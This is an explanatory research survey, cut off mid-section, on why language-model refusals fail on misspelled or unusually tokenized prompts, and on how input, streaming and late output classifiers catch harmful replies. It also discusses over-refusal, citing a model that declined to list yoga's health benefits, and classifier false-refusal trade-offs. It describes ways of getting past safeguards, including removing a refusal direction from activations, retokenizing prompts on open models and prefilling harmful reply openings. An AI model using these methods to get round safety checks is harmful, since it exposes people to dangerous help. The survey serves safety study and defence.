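# How unusual input strings weaken refusals in language models, and what late output classifiers catch

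## How a request becomes a reply, and where safety checks sit

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to decline dangerous requests, such as one for help with a chemical weapon. Researchers call this learned behaviour refusal. It can fail when a request reaches the model as an unusual string, with stray characters, odd spellings or an unusual division into pieces, even though the model still understands the request. Developers therefore also run classifiers, separate programs that label text as harmful or harmless. Some classifiers judge the request, while others judge the reply, either as the model writes it or only near the end. How useful a late verdict is depends on how much has already happened by then, which is easiest to see by following one request from start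 to finish.

### From characters to tokens

Suppose a user types "Why does my cat sleep so much?" The computer stores the sentence as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, using UTF-8, a standard that covers nearly every script in use. An English letter, a space or a question mark takes one byte, so this sentence is 30 bytes long. An accented letter such as é takes two bytes, most Chinese characters take three and most emoji take at least four.

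A program called a tokenizer then cuts the bytes into tokens, fixed pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. Each token has a number, and the model works on these numbers. A typical tokenizer would cut the cat sentence into eight tokens: the seven words and the question mark, with each word after the first including the space before it. The list of all available tokens is the vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined models with vocabularies ranging from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

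Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. To build the vocabulary, a training program splits a large body of text into bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, adds the merged pair as a new token, and repeats. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in fragments. The tokenizer then splits any new text into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always gives the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

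The same text can also be split into other tokens from the vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "cat" with its leading space, which the tokenizer would normally keep as one token. It can also be split into a space and "cat", or into a space, "c" and "at". *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) defines a tokenization as valid if all its pieces are in the vocabulary and together spell exactly the original text. A text of *n* bytes has *n* − 1 gaps between bytes, and each gap can be cut or left uncut, so the text has at most 2 to the power *n* − 1 tokenizations. For the cat sentence, that maximum is about 537 million. The true number is lower because many of the possible pieces aren't in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially with length.

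A model normally receives only one of the valid token sequences for a given text, because the same tokenizer prepares both the training text and users' messages. Someone typing into a chat window supplies characters and can't control how the tokenizer cuts them. Retokenization, which means cutting the same text into a different valid sequence, requires control over the tokens themselves, which anyone running an openly released model on their own computer has. The other sequences are unfamiliar to the model but still possible. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the usual last step of the computation gives every token string a probability above zero, typically a small one. Models trained to follow instructions also keep much of their accuracy when the prompt is cut in an unfamiliar way.

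Typed text can also be unusual. A misspelled word gets its canonical tokenization, but that may be a run of fragments that rarely appeared in that order in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo describe how the vocabulary can also include tokens that hardly ever occurred in that data, because developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller body of text.

### From tokens to a reply

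The model receives more than the user's eight tokens. Chat software uses a fixed layout, called a chat template, to join the whole conversation into one string, with markers to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* gives an example of such a string and warns that models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The markers are often control tokens, which developers define by hand and which, as Land and Bartolo note, typically bypass the first stage of ordinary tokenization. Only these markers separate the user's words from the assistant's in the tokens the model receives.

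The model uses that row to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the row and runs the model again on the longer row. For the cat question, the first token might be "Cats" and the next "sleep", and this repeats until the model produces a marker for the end of the reply. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. Most chat products stream the answer, showing each piece as soon as it exists, so the user reads the opening before the model has computed the ending.

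Zheng and colleagues noticed that even when a prompt was split into tokens in an unusual way, the models they tested still produced replies with the standard token splits. An oddity that weakens a refusal therefore tends to stay in the prompt, and a classifier that checks the reply usually receives ordinary text, unless the user has asked for the answer in a disguised form.

### What each check knows, and what it can still prevent

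Safeguards can sit inside the model or around it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists post-training, the stage at which a model learns to refuse, as a model-level measure, and monitoring and access control as deployment-level measures. Companies commonly combine the two kinds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's combination of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as "defense in depth". Microsoft runs both the prompt and the reply through a set of classification models in its Azure OpenAI Service.

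An input classifier checks the prompt before the model writes anything. If it blocks the prompt, the model produces no harmful text. But because it checks only the prompt, it can miss harm that first appears in the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a classifier from the company Astroware AI, gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into instructions for making a poison.

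If the prompt passes, the next safeguard is the model's own refusal. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other reply, using the whole conversation and what it has written so far. No separate mechanism triggers it. A refusal doesn't have to be total. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes training a model to be as helpful as it safely can, which suits questions with both innocent and dangerous uses. The company's example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a holiday show or building explosives. A successful refusal prevents all the harm, but it depends on how the model reacts to the particular tokens it received, and unusual strings disturb that reaction.

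A streaming classifier repeatedly checks a reply as the model writes it. Each check covers the text so far and, in some designs, the prompt. The classifier can block text that has not yet appeared on the user's screen, but it cannot take back what the user has read. The text so far is often ambiguous. According to Lenin and colleagues, a sentence that begins by naming the first thing a chemist would need may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Streaming therefore adds two errors to the usual ones of blocking harmless text and missing harmful text. The classifier may stop a reply that would have stayed harmless, or recognise a harmful reply only after the user has read the harmful part.

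A late check waits until most or all of the reply exists, so it has the most complete evidence of any output check. If the product holds the reply back until the verdict, a late check can block all of it, but the user would see nothing for 20 seconds while a 1,000-token answer was generated at 50 tokens a second. If the product streams, the text is already on the screen when the verdict arrives. Lenin and colleagues consider checking after the fact suitable for auditing replies in bulk but inadequate for live chat. That judgement is fair for a single reply, but a late verdict can still bring in a human reviewer or end the conversation before the next question. This matters because many of the worst uses take more than one answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of illegally manufacturing substances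 at scale, which would require many exchanges with the model.

Sharma and colleagues compare stacked safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice lies over solid cheese in the next. The comparison holds only if the safeguards fail on different occasions. A strange prompt may disrupt both the refusal and the input classifier, because both work from it. The output classifiers work from different text, so they are less likely to fail at the same time.

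### Accidents and adversaries

Most unusual strings reach a model by accident. People mistype, paste program code or log files into a question, write in scripts that were rare in the training data, or copy text that another program has damaged, leaving half of a multi-byte character behind. Software agents also introduce unusual strings when they fetch web pages and documents that nobody has cleaned. The rest come from adversaries, who try one variant of a dangerous request after another until the model answers.

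Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand odd variants of a dangerous request gets past a model that would otherwise refuse it. For accidental variants, this average is nearly all a developer needs to estimate the risk. If a thousand people a day make a dangerous request with a typo, the developer should expect about one failure a day, and can weigh the harm from that failure against the drawbacks of a stricter check. Most people who mistype are asking for something harmless, so a needless refusal is the more likely harm to them. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that tolerance for unusual tokenizations varies between languages, so the average hides some variation even for accidents.

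An adversary needs only one success and chooses how often to try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is 63 percent after a thousand attempts and above 99 percent after five thousand. Real attempts are not independent. The model may refuse every variant of some requests, in which case the formula would overstate the risk. But an adversary who learns from each response can do much better than one who tries variants at random.

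How much better depends on how unevenly failures are distributed across inputs, and a measurement by Wolf and colleagues suggests the distribution is very uneven. They took twenty sentences, split one token at a time at each of the 526 places the vocabulary allowed, and recorded how each split changed the probability a model gave to a fixed continuation. The median split lowered that probability by about a tenth, while the worst cut it to less than a fiftieth. The experiment tested prediction in a model without safety training, so it doesn't measure how often refusals fail. It does show that typical inputs can have a small effect while rare ones, which a search can find, have a large one.

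Testing against adversaries looks for the most successful attack instead of averaging over random errors. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most requests in a harmful domain. They then looked at the best result anyone achieved.

### Coverage, threshold, false refusal and leak

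A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is how high the score must be before the system acts. The table below uses invented counts for one streaming classifier at two thresholds. It assumes 10,000 replies to ordinary English prompts about chemistry, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 harmless.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies stopped (of 100) | 80 | 95 |
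| Harmless replies blocked (of 9,900) | 10 | 99 |
| Average harmful tokens shown before a stop | 40 | 15 |

Coverage is the share of harmful replies that the check stops, here 80 percent at the higher threshold and 95 percent at the lower. Each figure applies only to the kinds of harm and input used to measure it. If coverage is 95 percent on chemistry prompts in ordinary English, it could still be low on prompts about computer viruses, or on the same chemistry requests in garbled spelling.

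A false refusal occurs when the model or a classifier declines or blocks a harmless request. In the table, the rate rises from about 0.1 percent to 1 percent as the threshold falls. Harmless replies are so much more common than harmful ones that the classifier at the lower threshold stops 99 harmless replies along with 95 harmful ones, so more than half of the replies it stops are harmless. Developers therefore cannot simply keep lowering the threshold until nothing harmful gets through.

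The leak is the harmful text that reaches the user before a check stops the reply. Coverage, the share of harmful replies that a check stops, does not measure it. If the dangerous part of a reply is 30 tokens long and the classifier stops the reply 40 tokens after that part begins, the reply counts as stopped even though the user has read the whole dangerous part. A late check on streamed replies can therefore reach full coverage and still leak nearly every word. The same check would leak nothing if the system held each reply back until the check finished.

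How much harmful text reaches the user also depends on the software that acts on the output classifier's decision. During the attacks on Anthropic's system, Sharma and colleagues traced a report that first looked like a universal jailbreak to an error in this surrounding software, which had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the reply as harmful.

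## How models learn to refuse, and why the learning is narrow

A language model learns to refuse late in its training, from a much narrower range of text than it learned language from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the usual order. Anthropic first pretrains the model on public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, then post-trains it to be an assistant with the values the company wants.

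A base model, which has only gone through pretraining, continues text and seldom refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The base model gave harmful replies to 69 percent of them and the chat version to none. Post-training works on plainly worded requests. How well it works on other requests depends on what the model learned from the training examples.

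### What the training examples teach

Developers mostly use two methods to teach models to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good replies, and training adjusts its weights to make each token of the good reply more probable. For a dangerous request, the good reply is a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more probable. Neither method gives the model a definition of harm, and many rules would fit the same examples, including crude ones based on particular words.

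In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how the wording of training examples affects which rule a model learns. They split each refusal into a stock sentence ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reason that follows it. They then trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, keeping the requests the same and varying the replies. Two of their tests used dangerous requests, and two used harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to blow up a balloon.

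Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the stock sentence plus the reason, complied with 2 percent of the dangerous requests in both tests but answered only 39 and 41 percent of the harmless ones. After training on the reasons alone, it complied with 2 and 6 percent of the dangerous requests and answered 71 and 60 percent of the harmless ones. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock sentence encourages the model to rely on surface cues. The same few words follow every dangerous request in the training set, so a model can learn to produce them whenever a request contains a term like "blow up" or "shoot".

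A rule of that kind should also miss dangerous requests that lack the usual words, but the evidence for this is weaker. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, the models trained on reasons alone did only about as well as those trained on both parts. The experiment also used only a few hundred safety examples, while a commercial developer can use many more.

### A signal at the end of the prompt

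As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 entries. Each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the activations at the end of the prompt reflect the whole request. The tokens there are the chat template's closing markers, which follow the user's last word. The model computes the first token of its reply from the last marker's position, so the markers' positions are a natural place to look for signs that it is about to refuse.

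Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations. For a given layer and position, the refusal direction *r* is the difference between the two averages:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) − (1/*m*) Σ *h*(*yⱼ*)

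Here *h* is the activation, *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the harmful instructions and *y*₁ to *yₘ* the harmless ones. Suppose an activation had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first entry. Arditi and colleagues computed one such direction for every layer and template position, then used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the one that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour.

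They then changed the activations while the model ran. Adding *r* to the activation of a harmless request moves it towards the harmful average, in the toy example from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Removing the direction means subtracting the part of an activation that lies along it, which would turn (3, 1) into (0, 1). With the direction added, the models refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests that they had refused nearly every time before. The experiment therefore shows more than a correlation, because changing the activations along this direction could both cause refusals and suppress them.

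Researchers still use the method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, applies the same formula to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But later findings weaken the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can each control it, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds a different direction for each. Yet adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The original direction is best understood as one effective way to control a mechanism with several parts.

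### Registering harm without refusing

The 2024 experiment could not show whether the direction represented harm or refusal. The chat models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so sorting the instructions by harmfulness or by refusal produced almost the same two groups. Separating harm from refusal requires cases where the model answers a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one.

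Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sorted plainly worded instructions into four groups by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. They then compared the model's activations at two positions. The activations clustered by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and by refusal at the last token of the chat template. So when the model answered a harmful instruction, its activations tended to resemble those for other harmful instructions at the first position, but those for accepted, harmless instructions a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues also found that models refuse harmful instructions much less often when the template's closing tokens are missing, which suggests that some refusals form while the model processes those tokens.

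Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two signals have different effects. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Judging the instruction harmful would lead to "Certainly", while a mere tendency to refuse would favour "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions tended to switch the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

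A reader objected that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by bringing out the words of a refusal. The harmfulness direction is also in doubt. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites an argument by Li and colleagues that a difference of averages taken at the user's last token can reflect vocabulary. Saying that a model registers harm therefore means only that its activations resemble those for harmful requests, not that it has a concept of harm that holds for any wording.

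The separation also varies by layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the two directions in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28, where one signal can be strong while the other is weak. Successful jailbreaks weakened one or both signals in the prompt, but signs of harm reappeared in the activations once the model was writing the harmful reply, usually too late to redirect it.

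*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result from much deeper in the reply. When its experimenters inserted the template's assistant marker partway through a harmful answer, the activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation became clearer as the answer got longer. Activations at ordinary reply tokens separated the two much less clearly. The model therefore has information about whether the text is harmful, but nothing in normal generation makes it act on that information.

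Chua and colleagues tried to build the missing connection between recognizing harm and refusing. Their training method rewards the model for activating both directions on harmful material, in the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the reply, and neither on harmless material. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak fell to less than a quarter of its former level, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than before. This supports the view that part of the weakness is in the connection between recognition and refusal, and that ordinary training does not fix it.

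### Mismatched generalization

The best-known explanation of why refusals fail on unusual text predates these measurements. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called it mismatched generalization. The explanation starts from the claim, which is hard to dispute, that pretraining covers far more forms of text than safety training does. A web crawl contains misspellings, dialects, program code, encoded data and hundreds of languages, while people who write safety examples mostly write ordinary requests.

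The next assumption is that the ability to follow instructions extends across most of that range, even though instruction training is also fairly narrow. The evidence for this is good too. Models tolerate unfamiliar tokenizations, and GPT-4 could follow instructions in an encoding that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand.

The contested premise is that refusal generalizes to fewer kinds of text than instruction-following does. If so, there must be some requests that the model understands well enough to answer but doesn't refuse. Wei and colleagues add that this gap may be wider in larger models, because each new kind of text a model learns to read is one that safety training may not have covered. They conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simple filter can't flag a request written in a code it can't decode.

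Wei and colleagues have weak direct evidence for the contested premise. GPT-4 complied with about one of 32 dangerous requests in plain English and about three when only the form of the request changed, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger effects came from prompts that changed several things at once, including the form of the reply, so they don't isolate the effect of unusual input. The researchers had no access to the commercial models' training data or activations, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect.

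A better test would pair dangerous and harmless requests in the same unusual form. Suppose garbled spelling lowers a model's accuracy on harmless questions from 95 to 90 percent and its refusals of dangerous requests from 98 to 60 percent. Refusal would then have fallen much more than understanding, as the hypothesis predicts. If refusals fell only to 97 percent, the hypothesis would be wrong for that kind of garbling. If refusals and accuracy both fell sharply, the more likely explanation would be that the model no longer understood the text, and its "compliant" replies to dangerous requests would probably be useless.

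Another test is to add dangerous requests in the unusual form to the safety training. If missing examples cause the failure, this retraining should restore refusal for that form. If it doesn't, the failure must have another cause. Wei and colleagues propose a second cause, competing objectives, in which the model's training to follow instructions and continue text naturally conflicts with its training to refuse. This can happen even when the request is spelled normally.

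Because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, an unusual string could weaken refusals in two ways. It might prevent the model from registering harm, or it might leave that signal intact and disrupt only the step from harm to refusal. More varied examples of harmful requests would help in the first case, while the second would need a stronger link between harm and refusal, like the one Chua and colleagues trained. Counting refusals can't distinguish the two cases, so an experimenter would also have to measure the model's activations.

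### Why so much depends on the first tokens

A refusal depends mostly on its opening words. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to the 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 percent of the time. Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" almost exactly as often.

Refusal openings reduce harmful replies even in models without safety training. When Qi and colleagues made the Llama-2 and Gemma base models begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and then continue, the share of harmful replies fell from 69 to 2 percent for Llama-2 and from 85 to 1 percent for Gemma. People who write such words seldom go on to give the help they have just declined, and base models learn that pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a refusal opening likely, because the model has already learned in pretraining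 how to continue it.

To see whether training had taken this shortcut, they compared each chat model with its base version, token by token, along a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* for the next token:

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *D* is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In both model families, *D* was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the chat model's predictions were similar to the base model's.

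Training can make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of that token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. Training that measures only this total would count the result as a success, even though the second probability has hardly changed.

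The usual methods also do little to change that second number. People writing examples for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally begin a dangerous answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the scoring system rates only what the model writes, so a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would write after a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues then supplied the missing examples by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 dangerous requests, half the time placing between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. When given the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 42 to 57 percent of cases before this training and 3 to 5 percent afterwards. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the effect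 further into the reply by training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of the reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. Shallow refusal is thus a common result of training that developers can reduce.

The shallow kind of narrowness matters for unusual strings because it lets a small disturbance prevent a refusal. The prompt only has to shift the probabilities at the start of the reply so that something other than a refusal comes first. It doesn't have to remove everything the model learned about harm. Since the model tends to continue what it has begun, it may then carry on without refusing.

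### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before the answer, which gives them more opportunity to change course. This also changes how the response opens. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained to imitate the reasoning style of its R1 model. The study paired each with an ordinary chat model from the same family and gave both models in a pair the same 100 harmful prompts.

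Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the activations at each token pointed along a set of refusal directions taken from the chat model, averaged over all layers. While the models processed the prompt, this signal in the reasoning models partly followed the signal in the chat models. At the first token of the reply, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models. The gap widened at that point by 189 percent of the signal's average size for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100 percent for the 14-billion Qwen pair and only 20 percent for the 7-billion Qwen pair.

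The reasoning models nearly always began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright". To test whether this opening mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced it with the word "Safety" and let the model continue. On StrongReject, a collection of harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies fell from 37 to 4 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49 to 20 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Longer openings of up to eight tokens were not consistently better.

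They also trained an artificial token to do the same job. Placed directly before the reply, it cut unsafe replies to 2 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model and 5 percent in the 7-billion-parameter one. A token trained the same way but placed at the start of the prompt didn't help, which is good evidence that the position matters. The token before the reply also raised false refusals, from 5 to 12 percent in the larger model and from 13 to 37 percent in the smaller.

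The drop at the first token is an unreliable marker of danger, because the 8-billion-parameter model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless prompts. The models also began many replies with "Okay" and then refused, so a compliant opening determines the outcome less firmly when a long chain of reasoning follows. The 7-billion-parameter pair is an imperfect match because DeepSeek built its model from a version specialised in mathematics. All three models are weak by current standards. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, gave unsafe replies to only 6 percent of the StrongReject requests without any intervention.

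### Refusal signals in diffusion models

In all these models, the first tokens of the reply are also the first ones the model produces, so we can't tell whether their influence comes from their position in the text or from their timing. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate the two because they can fill in a reply in any order. Such a model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks. At each step, it predicts a token for every remaining blank and keeps some of the predictions, until no blanks are left.

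In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, by fixing a short refusal at different positions in a 128-token reply before the first step. The base version of LLaDA, which has no safety training, normally gave unsafe replies to 86 percent of harmful requests. That rate fell to 8 percent with the refusal at the beginning of the reply, and to 42 percent with it three-quarters of the way through. Timing therefore matters as well as position, since a refusal fixed before the first step reduced unsafe replies even when it was placed late in the reply.

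They then tracked the safety-trained versions during normal generation and counted how often a word associated with refusal became the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions. This happened in 98 percent of LLaDA's unsafe replies and 96 percent of Dream's. But LLaDA fixed such a word in place in only 4 percent of its unsafe replies and Dream in only 2 percent, compared with 98 and 100 percent of their safe replies. The signal lasted about 7 consecutive steps before an unsafe reply and 21 before a safe one in LLaDA, and about 5 and 19 in Dream.

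The 98 and 96 percent figures probably overstate how close the models came to refusing. A refusal word counted if it ranked first at just one of 16 positions, at any step. Dream's list of refusal words also includes "really" and "information", which occur in many compliant answers. Wang and colleagues had filtered the list against harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming tasks, where such words are rare. The difference in how long the signal lasted is more informative, because it compares safe and unsafe replies using the same list.

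If a fading signal causes some of the failures, making the refusal word final sooner should prevent them. Wang and colleagues changed the generation software to do this whenever the signal stayed strong for three steps in a row. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, unsafe replies fell from 29 to 23 percent in LLaDA and from 10 to 5 percent in Dream, with almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics and news classification. Most of LLaDA's failures remained, so a refusal that appears and then fades can explain only some of them.

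## When the same text is cut into different tokens

A misspelled or encoded request differs from a plain one in both its text and its tokens, so if a model answers it instead of refusing, either difference could be the cause. Retokenization splits the same text into different tokens without changing a byte, so any change in behaviour must come from the split. Wolf and colleagues used it to study refusal in three small open models. They ran most of their experiments on the chat version of OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

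### Valid tokenizations and depth

For a text *x*, Wolf and colleagues write *T*(*x*) for the set of all its valid tokenizations. They measure how far a tokenization *t* is from the canonical one, *t*₀, by its depth, which is the number of added tokens:

*d*(*t*) = |*t*| − |*t*₀|

The bars stand for the number of tokens in a sequence. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "revolution" with a toy vocabulary of all the single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The canonical tokenization is one token, the whole word. Cutting it into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" gives four tokens, so the depth is 3. Spelling it out letter by letter gives ten tokens and the maximum depth, 9. Many cuts can share a depth. For example, splitting either "re" or "ol" into letters in the four-token version gives a depth of 4.

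In their refusal experiments, Wolf and colleagues retokenized only the user's instruction. The chat template's markers kept their usual tokens, so a damaged template can't have caused a refusal to fail.

### How well models read unusual cuts

A drop in refusals would mean little if the model could no longer interpret the request. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, with the prompts cut into tokens at random. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 percent and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1 percent. When the prompts were cut into single characters, the figures were 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent. The models that scored best on ordinary prompts also lost the least, and finer cuts generally reduced performance more.

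Cutting the text in an unusual way even improved performance on a few tasks. The Llama tokenizer groups the digits of long numbers into threes from the left, so a million becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

Models seem to manage this by rebuilding the usual words early in their processing. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, cut questions into single characters and looked for the original tokens in the activations. They compared each activation with the model's stored representation of every token in the vocabulary, listed the five best matches, and counted how many of the original tokens appeared in any list. At the best layer, the lists included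 about 96 percent of the original tokens in Gemma-2-9B, 51 to 55 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 56 to 71 percent in Llama-3.2-3B.

Yang and colleagues then blocked attention (the operation that combines information from different positions in the text) among the letters of the same word in the early layers. The models recovered fewer words and answered fewer questions correctly. Erasing the recovered words from the activations also lowered accuracy if the erasing began in an early layer, but made little difference if it began late. The models therefore use the rebuilt words. However, the number of words recovered is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama on most of the tests, yet its accuracy fell by only 2 to 9 points on character-level text, compared with 31 to 36 for Llama.

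This tolerance develops even though training almost never includes such cuts. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining and measured how far retokenizing a programming problem moved the activation at the end of the prompt. The shift shrank during training in every layer they tracked except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. That last layer differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, so the growth there may reflect scale more than content. The shift never disappeared in any of the layers, so the model still treated the two versions of the prompt somewhat differently.

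Language models learn to reply fluently to prompts split into unusual tokens during instruction training. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models character-level prompts, the models wrote garbled text full of doubled letters, but the same models wrote normally after supervised fine-tuning. The base models could already understand the input. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated a retokenized word 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.0 percent for the chat version. But both versions scored close to chance when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split into unusual tokens.

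Zheng and colleagues infer that models treat unusual tokenizations as spelling mistakes. A base model continues in what looks like the same style, whereas a chat model has learned that its reply needn't resemble the user's message. In support of this, a small Llama model fine-tuned without a template between instruction and reply produced incoherent output.

### Languages other than English

Most of this evidence comes from English text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* extends it to 27 languages and six tasks. Splitting the text into tokens at random lowered scores by an average of 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 percent for Qwen3-8B and 10 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Scores tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

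Longer prompts explain little of the loss in accuracy. When the experimenters used only ways of splitting the text that added at most 5 percent to the number of tokens, accuracy on one set of questions still fell from 78.3 to 73.0 percent in Arabic and from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian, though it barely changed in English, from 88.0 to 87.9 percent. The study does not separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of the amount of training text in each language.

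The number of ways to retokenize a text also varies enormously. Qwen's tokenizer already cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical test sentence has about a dozen valid tokenizations. Under Gemma's tokenizer, a typical Gujarati sentence has around 10⁶⁰. Accordingly, retokenizing Gujarati lowered Qwen's accuracy by less than 2 points and Gemma's by about 4.

The same experimenters trained Qwen3-8B on English questions cut into tokens in many different ways. Accuracy on randomly cut questions, averaged over all the languages, rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose similarly, from 78.3 to 81.8 percent. The training made the model better at the task in general but no less sensitive to the cut, as the relative loss from random cuts stayed at about 8.6 percent.

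None of these experiments measured refusal. In languages where splitting text into unusual tokens weakens refusals, it may also make the model less able to understand the request, so its unsafe replies could be of little use. Determining which effect is larger requires testing both in the same language.

### A few cuts have most of the effect

Wolf and colleagues' experiment with 526 single splits used harmless sentences and the base version of OLMo-2-7B. For each tokenization *t*, they measured how hard the model found it to predict the sentence's fixed continuation *y*:

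*f*(*t*) = −log *P*(*y* | *t*)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The median split added 0.11 nats, which lowers the probability by about a tenth.

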